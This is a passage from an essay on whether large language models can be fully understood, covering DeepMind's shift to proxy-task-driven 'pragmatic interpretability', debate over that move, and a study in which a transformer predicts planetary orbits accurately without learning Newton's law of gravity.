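In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well. The team now measures its progress with *proxy tasks*, tests that stand in for those problems and give a clear result.

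Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, earlier worked out how a small network adds on a clock face. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he presents the change as a way to have more effect on the safety of today's models. He has also become less hopeful about the original goal, and says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that "this idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out". He sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy details to give the firm guarantees that some people want. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

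A laboratory could change direction because the problem is urgent or because it has evidence that a complete theory won't come. If powerful systems will arrive within a few years, a method that catches some bad behaviour now is worth more than a complete theory in 30 years, even if the theory is certain to come. Since urgency alone would justify the change, a laboratory's decision to make it is only weak evidence that the theory won't come.

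The evidence is mixed. Dictionaries performed poorly on practical tests, graphs are informative for only a minority of prompts, and errors build up over layers. But these are failures of particular methods that are only a few years old, and some of the gaps have already narrowed, as when Kamath and colleagues added attention to the graphs. Nobody has proved that a large model cannot be understood. Nanda's claim about guarantees does not rule out explanation either, since a doctor can understand a disease without being able to guarantee how any patient will respond.

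Optimists give several replies. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that something like an MRI scan for AI could be possible in five to ten years. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that scientists can rarely predict what a major breakthrough will be good for. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when researchers use proxy tasks, interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's insides. Interpretability work then survives if it scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

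The point about Newton and Darwin gives some people a reason to keep trying, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed, because most research without a clear application doesn't lead to a major theory. The worry about proxy tasks is that a probe can detect harmful prompts very well without showing anything about what determines the model's response to them.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

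Good predictions and understanding can also come apart inside a network. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets around stars. It learned to predict the planets' future positions accurately. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes simple:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A system that had been using this law to predict orbits should have done the new task easily, but the transformer's forces were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted these forces, they got complicated expressions that looked nothing like Newton's and that differed between samples of solar systems.

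A simple case shows how a system can predict an orbit without knowing about gravity. For a planet that moves steadily round a circle, each horizontal position *x* follows from the previous two:

$$x_{\text{next}} = c\,x_{\text{now}} - x_{\text{before}}$$

If the planet moves 30 degrees at a time, the first three positions are 1, 0.87 and 0.5. These give a *c* of 1.73, and the rule then correctly predicts 0 for the fourth position. The rule will predict this planet's position forever, but it contains no masses, distances or forces, so it can't predict how a planet would move around a heavier star.

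The further training is only an indirect test, since a network might represent something that it fails to apply to a new task. But the result makes it unlikely that the transformer was using a general law of gravity. It also complicates the argument about compression, in which Lillicrap and Kording expect networks to be hard to describe because the world is. Newton's law describes orbits very briefly, but the transformer probably didn't learn it, and a correct account of what the transformer does might be long and full of special cases.

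The same test applies to our explanations of networks. An account that only predicts a model's usual answers is like the rule for the circle. To understand the model, we need an account that is shorter than a list of its behaviour and still holds when we change something. The two-path account of addition does this fairly well. A table of two-digit sums has 10,000 entries, but the account needs only a table of 100 pairs of digits and a way of estimating size. It also explains why changing one feature moved a publication date from 1995 to 1998. However, it did not predict the answer 91, and it covers one of the simplest things that Claude can do. Nobody knows how many more accounts like it we would need, or how much of the model's behaviour they would leave unexplained.
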